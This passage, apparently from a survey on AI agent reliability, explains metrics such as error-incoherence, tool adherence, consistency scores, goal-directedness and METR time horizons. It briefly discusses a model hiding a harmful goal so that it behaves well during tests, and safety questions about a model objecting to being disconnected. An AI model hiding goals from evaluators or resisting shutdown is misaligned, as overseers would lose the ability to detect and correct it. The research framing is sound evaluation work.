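| Nine in ten | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

For a model that picks one of two options outright, dividing variance by error gives q, so error-incoherence on a single question equals accuracy. A model that errs once in ten runs scores 0.9 because its rare errors differ from its usual answer. The measure is undefined for a model that is always right, because its error is zero.

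With more options, models with the same accuracy can have different error-incoherence. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly a quarter of the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.5 if it spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other three options, and 0.25 if it picks the same option every time it is wrong.

For a set of questions, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error, so questions with a lot of error affect the score most. If a model always fails one two-option question and fails another once in ten runs, its score for the pair is 0.18 / 2.20, or about 0.08. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic error, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier error does. They report the same general patterns with both.

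The paper's first abstract called the measure "incoherence", and critics objected that it has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent, while a model that almost never errs would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were scattered. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, accepted the point about the broken model. He replied that scattered errors are still preferable, because a model that made them would not pursue an unintended goal consistently across runs or over time. Another team member conceded that they had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within one transcript are related. The current version of the paper calls the measure "error-incoherence".

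Sohl-Dickstein's reply is stronger for consistency across runs than for consistency over time. An agent could settle on a different wrong goal in each run and pursue it steadily to the end. Its error-incoherence would be high, even though each trace would look orderly. He cited the finding that error-incoherence rises with length, but that finding also comes from comparing runs.

Critics also noted that varying one's behaviour can be the best strategy, as when a poker player bluffs at random. This objection matters less for most of the paper's tests, which compare results, so two different repairs that pass the same software tests add no variance.

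### How the researchers tested the models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. They collected at least 30 samples from these models for each question or task. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

| Task | What varied between samples | What the researchers compared |
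|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge) | Chance, and the worked examples in the prompt | Answers with the correct option |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs) | Chance | Software tests passed with all the tests |
| Safety questions with options | Chance | Answers with the option labelled safe |
| Safety questions without options | Chance | Meanings of the answers with one another |
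| Synthetic optimiser | The starting point | The model's final position with the lowest point |

The safety questions asked, for example, whether the model would object to someone disconnecting it. On one question, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers in almost every sample, although the researchers chose this example because the answers varied so much. Without answer options, the researchers had no target to measure bias against, so they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning.

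On GPQA and MMLU, each model answered three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models to give a probability for every option, so that the models could express doubt instead of having to pick one.

On SWE-bench, scoring each software test separately shows differences that a single pass or fail for the whole task would hide. Suppose two agents each pass nine of a task's ten tests in every run, so neither ever completes the repair. One always fails the same test, while the other fails each of the ten tests equally often across runs. The first agent's error-incoherence is 0, and the second's is 0.9.

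### Errors in longer runs

The researchers grouped the GPQA questions by each model's average reasoning length and calculated error-incoherence for each group. It rose with reasoning length. On SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions, most steeply for o3-mini, which also had the lowest starting level. The safety questions showed a similar tendency, but for the multiple-choice ones the paper presents only the sets with a noticeable trend, so the tendency may be less general than it looks.

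The measured rise in error-incoherence on harder questions is informative, even if it is not surprising, because the score could have fallen instead. A hard question might lead a model to the same wrong answer every time, which would lower error-incoherence. On a two-option question, lower accuracy by itself would also reduce the score. Some readers thought the rise was bound to occur because harder questions produce more mistakes, but they assumed that mistakes are random.

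A more serious objection is that models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain the effect of length. Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by splitting each question's samples at the median reasoning length or, on SWE-bench, at the median number of actions. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

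Error-incoherence can differ at equal accuracy because the errors can be spread differently across questions. For example, a model might answer ten two-option questions many times each. If its short answers are always right on five questions and always wrong on the other five, it has 50% accuracy and an error-incoherence of 0. If its long answers are right half the time on every question, its accuracy is still 50%, but its error-incoherence is 0.5.

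Each half had only about 15 samples per question, and the team found that its estimates needed about 30 to settle. But both halves had about the same number, so this should not favour either much.

The comparison rules out differences in question difficulty as an explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. A critic suggested that on many questions a long argument can plausibly support more of the options than a short one, whichever model writes it. Alternatively, a model may write more because it is undecided between two answers. Either way, an unusually long run would still be a useful warning sign, but cutting the reasoning short might not make the answers more consistent.

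Another critic argued that the measure combines at least three failures with different remedies. An agent may lose track of something it read early in the run, never look up something it needed, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. To separate these, the critic proposed repeating the information just before the decision and explicitly letting the agent ask for more. Any failures that remained after both changes would be of the third kind. The critic expected lost information to cause most of the scatter, especially in long runs, but offered no measurements.

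Hägele and colleagues do not answer this criticism in the paper, and they write that their experiments did not explore why error-incoherence rises. In a revised summary of their work, they also acknowledge that describing complex incoherent behaviour in natural settings is an unsolved problem. Any of the three failures could be random or consistent. For example, an agent that never checks the rounding rule makes a consistent error, while one that checks it in only some runs makes a random error.

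### Larger models

Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

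Error-incoherence can rise as models improve if bias falls faster than variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4, and a larger one has 0.3 for both. The total error falls from 1.0 to 0.6, but the share from variance rises from 40% to 50%. In the Qwen3 results, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

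Critics complained that the paper's abstract emphasised the cases in which error-incoherence rose with model size, when in most experiments it fell or did not change. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall trend depends on how the experiments are weighted, and that error-incoherence clearly rose in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. He agreed that the relationship between model size and error-incoherence is complex, and the revised summary describes it as inconsistent.

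The two settings he had in mind are weak evidence about repeated runs. In one, a survey, five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, companies and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The coherence raters judged how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single set of goals, not how much its errors varied between runs. In the other, the synthetic optimiser, the models ran at temperature zero from 4,096 starting points, so the variance came from the different starts, and repeating a run from the same start would have added none. These models were also tiny, with at most about 5 million parameters.

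The smaller optimisers ended far from the target because they could not follow the right path for long. Critics therefore objected that bias from a lack of ability is weak evidence about bias from a tendency to pursue the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear. He wrote that a lack of ability could itself cause such a tendency, and wondered whether the objection was about intention.

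A model that does not know a fact may give the same wrong answer in every run, and so may a model that knows the fact but habitually answers otherwise. Both would have an error-incoherence of 0, so the measure cannot show whether a model needs knowledge or different habits.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They make an exception for goals that developers train by mistake, which would produce consistent errors. Critics objected that a model hiding a harmful goal could behave well throughout a test. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an unwanted outcome. That is true only if the test provokes the harmful behaviour, because otherwise the test records no error from it to divide into bias and variance.

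### Reasoning budgets and ensembling

Some developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On GPQA, higher budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally shorter and longer answers to the same question.

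A model with a bigger budget may be better at catching its own mistakes, but the researchers could not inspect how the budgets work. They counted the word "Wait" in Qwen3's reasoning as a sign of self-correction. The count had no clear link with error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU error-incoherence was higher when the word appeared more often.

Ensembling, which combines several answers to the same question, had a larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. If E is the number of answers in a group and the answers are independent,

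variance of the average = variance of one answer / E,

while the bias stays the same. The measurements followed this rule. For example, if a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.075 and the error-incoherence to about 0.43. The remaining error is mostly the model's consistent mistake, which no amount of averaging removes.

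Majority voting can make results worse. If a model is right 40% of the time on a two-option question, the majority of three independent answers is right only about 35% of the time.

Ensembling is also difficult to apply to agents. Hägele and colleagues note that it is often impractical for real actions because nobody can reset the world between attempts. A harness cannot take back emails an agent has sent, or average 32 edits to a billing program as it would average 32 probabilities. It could run the agent several times on separate copies of the files and keep one result, but it would need a way to identify the good one.

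### Runs that leave the usual path

The Hot Mess tests compare the results of runs and do not show where the runs diverged. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compares the tools that agents used during the runs. The data came from 22 models that had attempted the Tool Decathlon's 108 office and technical tasks three times each. Of 2,286 model-task pairs, 12.5% succeeded in all three runs, 65.0% failed in all three, and 22.5% had mixed results.

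Lee argues that the mixed results are failures of reliability, because the model solved the same task at least once. Some of the consistent failures may also be failures of reliability, because an agent with a 30% chance of solving a task would fail all three runs about a third of the time.

| Model | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times | Share of solved tasks with mixed results |
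|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 57.4% | 30.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.5% | 22.2% | 48.9% |
| o3 | 26.8% | 10.3% | 61.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 33.0% | 5.7% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 0% | 100% |

Stronger models generally solved their tasks more consistently. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors, because the first measure is divided by the number of tasks a model can solve and the second by its total error. Suppose a strong model always solves 80 of 100 tasks and solves the other 20 two times in three, while a weak model solves 10 tasks one time in three and never solves the other 90. The strong model has mixed results on 20% of the tasks it can solve, compared with 100% for the weak one. But the strong model's error-incoherence is 0.67, because all its errors are on tasks it usually solves, while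 the weak model's is only 0.02.

To measure departures from the usual path, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs of each task, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under test. If T is the set of tools in a run and C is the usual set, then

adherence = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|.

One task required an agent to fetch some data, write a file and declare the job done, with one tool for each. A run that used the first and last of these tools and one unrelated tool would score 2/4, or 0.5. GLM-4.6 finished this task in six steps in a successful run. In a failed run, it made the same choices for five steps, then fetched a web page at the sixth. It made 32 more calls outside the usual set and never wrote the file.

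That example is extreme. Among combinations with mixed results, adherence averaged only 0.06 higher in successful runs than in failed ones. Lee estimates that a difference of this size corresponds to a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The gap was too small to distinguish from chance during the first half of each run and became clear only near the end. Lee concludes that agents drift off the path gradually and that each departure makes another more likely.

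This may still be consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the faults behind failed runs usually occur early, because an agent can form a mistaken belief and keep calling the usual tools for some time. Lee's measure covers only tool names, so it would not detect the mistake until the agent began to choose different tools.

Lee argues that the link between adherence and success is causal because the model and task stay the same between runs and only chance differs. But chance can affect success in other ways. An unexpected tool error could make an agent both leave the path and fail. An agent that has already gone wrong may also start trying unusual tools because nothing else has worked, which would fit a gap that appears late. Lee acknowledges that an unmeasured event during a run could affect both adherence and success, and proposes an experiment that copies runs midway and redirects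 some of the copies.

Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, once they are three-quarters complete, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee assumes that a restarted run would follow the path as closely as a successful one. But an ordinary restart is just another attempt, and attempts in the mixed group succeeded only about 49% of the time. Restarting would therefore probably help less than Lee estimates, unless the harness also guided the agent towards the usual tools.

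Loops would barely affect this measure, because an agent that called one of the usual tools 50 times would have the same adherence as one that called it once. Lee found that after an error, agents retried the same tool about 47% of the time, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. This fits Jha and colleagues' finding that repetition was common in successful runs too.

### Scores for consistency between runs

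Other researchers give agents a score for consistency itself. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use

consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. The score is lowest when an agent succeeds half the time and highest when all its runs have the same outcome, good or bad. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a stricter measure, which asks how often every one of k runs succeeds. A run counts only if it also leaves any saved data correct and causes no damage elsewhere.

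The table compares these measures with error-incoherence for a task that an agent either passes or fails.

| Share of runs that succeed | Error-incoherence | Consistency score | Chance that three runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Half | 0.5 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Nine in ten | 0.9 | 0.64 | 73% |
| All | Undefined | 1 | 100% |

The consistency score is 1 both for an agent that always fails and for one that always succeeds, so it is useful only alongside a success rate.

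Runs with the same outcome can also differ in how the agent worked. Rabanser and colleagues measure how similar runs are in their use of resources such as tokens or time. For each resource, they divide the standard deviation across runs by the average. They then take the mean of these ratios, v, and score the agent as e^(−v). If token use is the only resource and its standard deviation is half the average, the score is about 0.61. An agent that looped in some runs but not others would tend to score low, even if it always reached the right answer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures, also lists scores for how similar an agent's outputs are and how stable its approach to a problem is.

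*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compares whole sequences of actions, measuring the mix of actions and their order separately. If one run reads a file, runs the tests, edits the file and runs the tests again, and another run swaps the first two steps, the mix is identical. But turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four steps, so the similarity in order is 0.5.

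The researchers ran GPT-5-mini in Codex and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands on three sets of tasks, and also varied the wording of the instructions or the agent's environment while keeping the goal the same. Outcomes stayed fairly consistent when the instructions were reworded, with scores of 0.75 to 0.90. Changing the environment often did more harm. When the researchers moved bug descriptions into a simulated issue tracker, Kimi-K2's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell to about 25%. It still used a very similar mix of actions to the original runs (0.93), but in a less similar order (0.55).

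A different order is not necessarily a fault, since an agent that has to fetch the bug report first should begin differently. Raj and colleagues found that most differences in the software tasks occurred early, when an agent might reasonably explore in different ways. In one set of data-processing tasks, Kimi-K2's runs diverged later, while it was assembling its results, which the researchers consider more worrying.

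### Failures that recur in every run

An agent can loop in the same way every time and score as perfectly consistent. Suppose that in all 30 runs it repeats the billing test from the wrong folder until it reaches the step limit. Its error-incoherence is 0 and its consistency score is 1. It uses the same resources each time and takes the same mix of actions in the same order. The scoring rule that Hägele and colleagues used on SWE-bench would also give its runs identical results, because they counted a run that reached its limit as having changed nothing. An agent that looped in only half the runs and fixed the test in the others would be more useful, but its error-incoherence would be higher, at 0.5.

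The consistency of errors also depends on the temperature setting. At temperature zero, a model tends to repeat its mistakes exactly. One of Pipis and colleagues' map networks often looped at temperature zero but nearly always reached the goal with some randomness. If it looped from a given start at temperature zero, running it again from there would have produced the same loop, so repeated runs would not have shown that the network could reach the goal.

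For this reason, Lee's interpretation of the 65% of combinations that failed in all three runs is open to question. Lee takes consistent failure as a sign that the model lacks the capability, but a strong habit would also make it fail every time. Mixed results are better evidence that a model has the ability, although a success may be a lucky guess when a task has only a few possible answers.

Raj and colleagues tested function calling, in which a model has to choose a function and fill in its arguments. When the task required XML, a way of marking up data with tags, Kimi-K2 succeeded in about 0.1% of cases. It kept producing XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags, which the software could not read. The same calls worked in JSON, a more common format for tool calls, so the model could choose the right functions. Repeated runs in XML alone would have hidden this, because they would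 have produced only more unreadable replies.

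## Tests that separate capability from disposition

Kimi-K2 could choose the right functions but failed because it kept writing broken XML around them. In such cases, linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating.

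*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence for language models without assuming human-like knowledge. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

### Why one failure does not show inability

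Researchers readily suspect that a model's good result came from memorised answers, but they often take a bad result as proof that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf consider this a bias, and describe three things that can make a competent model fail:

- The test demands something extra. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, or compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the model does not have to answer a question about grammar.
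- The model has too little computation. One experimental model had to decide what was "too big" when someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars had to buy larger jars. It chose "jars" after a few internal processing steps and "glow sticks" after more.
- Another process interferes. A small network learned a general method for a kind of addition but still got new sums wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier got in the way. It improved once further training had removed them.

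Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, draw on this work to argue that a failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if there is no equally good explanation compatible with the model having that ability. For example, models have difficulty counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so may fail because it has no direct access to the letters rather than because it can't count.

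The strawberry error doesn't reflect a disposition either, since dropping a habit wouldn't let the model see the letters. So even when a model is shown to be competent, its failure could come from a tendency or an obstacle. For example, an agent might repeat a command from the wrong folder out of habit, or because the harness cut off the error message.

"Ideal conditions" is also a vague phrase, so someone defending a model could blame every failure on some further obstacle. Testers can avoid this by naming the obstacle in advance, removing it and running the test again. If the model still fails after several such changes, inability becomes the better explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both attributing human-like tendencies to a model too easily and dismissing an ability because the model does not show it in a human way.

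### A measure of goal-directedness

To measure disposition, a researcher needs to compare what an agent does with what it could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

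R is the agent's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from random actions, and R_c is the best average score possible with the agent's measured capabilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random actions produce towers averaging 15 cm, the agent's capabilities allow an average of up to 18 cm, and it actually averages 17.1 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17.1 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.7.

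A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its capabilities, even if a more capable agent would have built a taller tower. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the agent's capabilities.

Finding R_c is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues divide each task into subtasks, measure the agent on each separately, and use the results to predict its score on the whole task. All the tasks involve three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high.

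| Task | What the agent has to do | Subtasks measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing possible divisions, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random disruptions | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
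| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first | All of the above |

Measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but the agent can take as many as it likes and average them. If it measured each block once, it would judge an 8.0 cm block to be taller than an 8.5 cm block about a third of the time. With 16 measurements of each, the chance falls to about 4%.

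For Information Gathering, the researchers recorded each model's errors when its only job was to estimate one block's height. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size on the full task. Suppose three blocks are really 9.0, 8.6 and 8.4 cm high, and the simulation draws errors of +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2 cm. The estimates are 9.1, 8.3 and 8.6 cm, so the simulated agent stacks the first and third blocks and gets 17.4 cm instead of 17.6. The average over 10,000 simulations gives R_c.

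### What the block tasks found

The team queried eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that required measuring was too small to be certain.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times. It then added "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor tower.

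Goal-directedness also differed from performance. No model performed perfectly on Plan and Execute, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used nearly all of their measured capability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others on the full task, so its goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

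The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Encouragement improved its results on Information Gathering and discouragement worsened them, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model scored far below the score predicted from its capabilities.

The method is less informative about loops. The team left out runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, so an endless loop would not lower a model's score. They also tried using the number of measurements to gauge persistence, but weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the measuring command, so a high count could reflect a loop instead of persistence. They therefore reported the median, which a few extreme runs hardly affect.

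### Whether combining skills is itself a skill

The formula treats the gap between R and R_c as a lack of goal-directedness. This is valid only if an agent that can do each subtask can also do them together. Suppose the agent in the tower example loses accuracy when it has to measure, remember and plan at once, so the best it can average is 17.1 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1, and the gap reflects inability rather than lack of effort.

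This objection is worth taking seriously because Sinha and colleagues' models could look up numbers or add them but struggled to do both. Everitt and colleagues tested one version of it, that a longer context makes the subtasks harder. They had the Gemini models estimate each block's height in turn within a single conversation and then build the towers. The models generally did better this way than when they received the whole task at once, so context length does not fully explain the gap.

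The same result suggests that the models could build a good tower from their own estimates. But the researchers had divided the work for them, so a model that could not organise the subtasks itself would still have passed. The researchers also read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, but for three of the four tasks the researchers had needed to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.

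Of the failures, the missing measurements are the hardest to attribute to inability. Measuring a block again only requires repeating a simple command, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had written that it should do so. A more direct test would be to give the model the whole task and tell it to measure each block ten times. If its score rose to the predicted level, it could evidently combine the skills, though the instruction would have made one decision for it.

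Researchers can also make the opposite error. If a model makes little effort on the subtasks, they will underestimate its capabilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. In one published run, Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked only to find a block's height, with no limit on measurements, but it stopped after three. A model that always stopped after three measurements could score as fully goal-directed.

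It can also be unclear which goal the agent is pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, partly because people can describe a goal in more or less detail. An agent that measures each block once is bad at pursuing the tallest tower, but could be excellent at pursuing a fairly tall tower built quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, and they measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. Their measure can show that an agent held back, but not why.

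These scores describe models from early 2025, and no direct replication with current models appears to exist. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in a maze drawn in text. When a key was needed to open a door, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key.

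They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict facts about the maze from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. A move that looks aimless on the real map may therefore be sensible on the model's inaccurate one, which would make the error one of perception. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so this evidence is indirect.

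### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

Too much or too little of a tendency can make an agent fail, whereas more ability seldom hurts. For example, an agent that never retries a failed command gives up too early, and one that always retries gets stuck. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore models success as requiring a tendency to fall within a suitable range.

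They start from a standard formula in educational testing, where the chance that someone with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The number a sets how sharply the chance rises around b. For a tendency, they let θ stand for its strength and give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)).

The first σ falls towards zero when the tendency is too weak, and the second falls towards zero when it is too strong. If r is half the width of the range, then a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)². With these values, success is certain in the middle of the range and about as likely as failure at its edges.

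Persistence makes a good example, although the researchers did not measure it. Suppose agents differ in their tendency to retry, on a scale from −3 to 3. When a database is still starting up, success requires a value between 0 and 3. When a file doesn't exist, it requires a value between −3 and 0. With a = 1, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Tendency to retry | Database starting up | File missing |
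|---|---|---|
| −1 | 14% | 95% |
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 95% | 14% |

An agent with a fixed tendency will not do well on both tasks. To succeed at both, it would have to distinguish the two error messages and adjust its behaviour, which is a capability. A looping agent may therefore have a useful habit but lack the ability to tell when to suspend it.

Verbosity fits the same model. The upper limit is low for a request for a one-line answer and higher for a difficult proof. If a test ignores length, it has no upper limit, and the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability. Such a test cannot detect verbosity unless the extra text also makes the answer wrong.

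Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four tendencies: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They used easy multiple-choice questions so that a lack of ability would seldom cause an error. For example, suppose an agent that slightly prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. It will fail if the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, but will probably succeed if the blue one holds $200. GPT-4.1 estimated the suitable range for each question.

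The researchers then used seven system prompts to push 12 models towards one extreme or the other. In most cases the measured tendency followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. Among the exceptions, a model called Nemo followed the prompts about risk almost perfectly (0.99) but hardly responded to those about sociability (0.12).

Adding tendencies to a list of required abilities only slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. On a set of questions, some of which had no answer, adding the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised the average chance of ranking a success above a failure from about 68% to 69%. On six other sets, the gain was about two percentage points when the predictor had not seen the set, and close to zero when it had. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more in long agent tasks, which they did not test.

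### Omission and inability

A model may leave something out because it is unable to produce it or because it is not disposed to include it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to separate these explanations. It contains 718 simulated conversations with people in crisis over suicide or self-harm, each with a list of things that clinicians think a good reply should do. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step towards getting help. In most of those conversations, the model still offered some route to human help.

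For each missed item, the researchers paired the model's own reply with one that included the item. They asked the same model which reply was better, without mentioning the item or saying who wrote either reply. Separately, they described the item and asked which reply satisfied it. They ran this test on 22 models.

| Preferred reply | Identifies the reply with the item | Share of missed items, by importance |
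|---|---|---|
| Its own | Yes | 85.0% |
| Either | No | 4.1% |
| The one with the item | Yes | About 11% |

The models could nearly always recognise what was missing, so they seldom failed to understand the requirement. But in most cases they still preferred their own reply, and they often argued that the omission was right. This suggests that the omissions came from a different standard for a good reply than the clinicians had, rather than from oversight or inability. The design does not show whose standard was better.

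The preference depended partly on the alternative reply. Models preferred the alternative in 10.4% of cases when it was the clinician's reply and in 34.0% when it was another model's. Models also tended to favour longer replies, but they still preferred their own 92.8% of the time when the two replies were of similar length.

Recognising a good reply is easier than writing one. In 300 conversations where the model had preferred a better reply to its own and named what its own lacked, the researchers showed it that explanation and asked it to rewrite its reply. The new reply included the missing item only 53.2% of the time. Some omissions may therefore involve a difficulty in writing that a recognition test cannot detect.

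A developer could adapt the design to the agent that runs its test from the wrong folder by asking it to choose between repeating the command and changing folders. If the agent still chose to repeat the command after the developer explained that the folder must contain the test, the failure would more likely be due to inability. The comparison should include the run's full history, since the repeated commands may affect the choice.

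### Changing the prompt, training, model or harness

The remaining tests change one condition and check whether the failure disappears, because repeating an unchanged run would not distinguish a strong habit from an inability.

| What changes | Result that suggests a disposition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The failure disappears after a change that adds no information about the solution | The new wording may supply a missing step |
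| Training | A little training on other tasks removes the failure | The training may teach the ability |
| Model | The failure remains in larger models that clearly have the ability | The larger model may have had different training |
| Harness | The same model succeeds with the same information | The harness may do the difficult part |

A prompt such as "really go for it" cleanly separates capability from disposition because it gives the model no information about the task. "Check which folder you are in" is a poor test because an agent that follows it may never have understood the error. Arike and colleagues' explicit prompt falls between the two, since it almost eliminated goal drift under pressure but also specified how the agent should treat the competing goal. If a prompt has no effect, that doesn't prove the model lacks the ability. For example, Nemo's measured sociability hardly changed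 with the prompt, although the questions were easy.

Training is harder to interpret because its purpose is to change what a model can do. The network that had learned to add but still gave memorised answers shows that further training can uncover an ability that is already there. Schmied and colleagues' rewards made their models try more untested buttons, which could have been a new skill or a change of habit. The less training a change takes, and the less the examples resemble the test, the more likely the model already had the ability. For example, if training on a few dozen examples of abandoning failed web searches also stopped an agent from repeating failed commands, the agent could probably already read error messages.

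When one model succeeds at a task, for example a larger one, this shows that the task is possible but is little evidence of whether another model could do it. In *DistressBench*, the best model satisfied 84.6% of the items about disclaimers, compared with 8.3% for the median model. Rein and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is achievable with current technology, but not that any particular model could have produced it.

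If a model succeeds when only the harness is changed, it was capable of at least the part of the task it did. In the comparison of step-by-step and whole-plan harnesses, Gemini-3-Flash almost stopped repeating calls when it planned ahead. But in Jha and colleagues' system, ordinary software chose where to look next, so the system's success does not show that the model could have chosen well.

The harness also determines how much a model can reason. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that without written reasoning, models like GPT-5.5 had even odds of answering questions that take people about three minutes. Agents with reasoning and tools can complete software tasks that take people hours. The figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but a developer who saw only the three-minute result would badly underestimate what these models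 can do.

### Longer tasks and METR's time horizons

If incoherence put a fixed limit on how long agents could work, the length of the tasks they complete would have stopped growing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this length using more than a hundred software tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

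P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the agent has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 2.4 hours.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
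| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others come from the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

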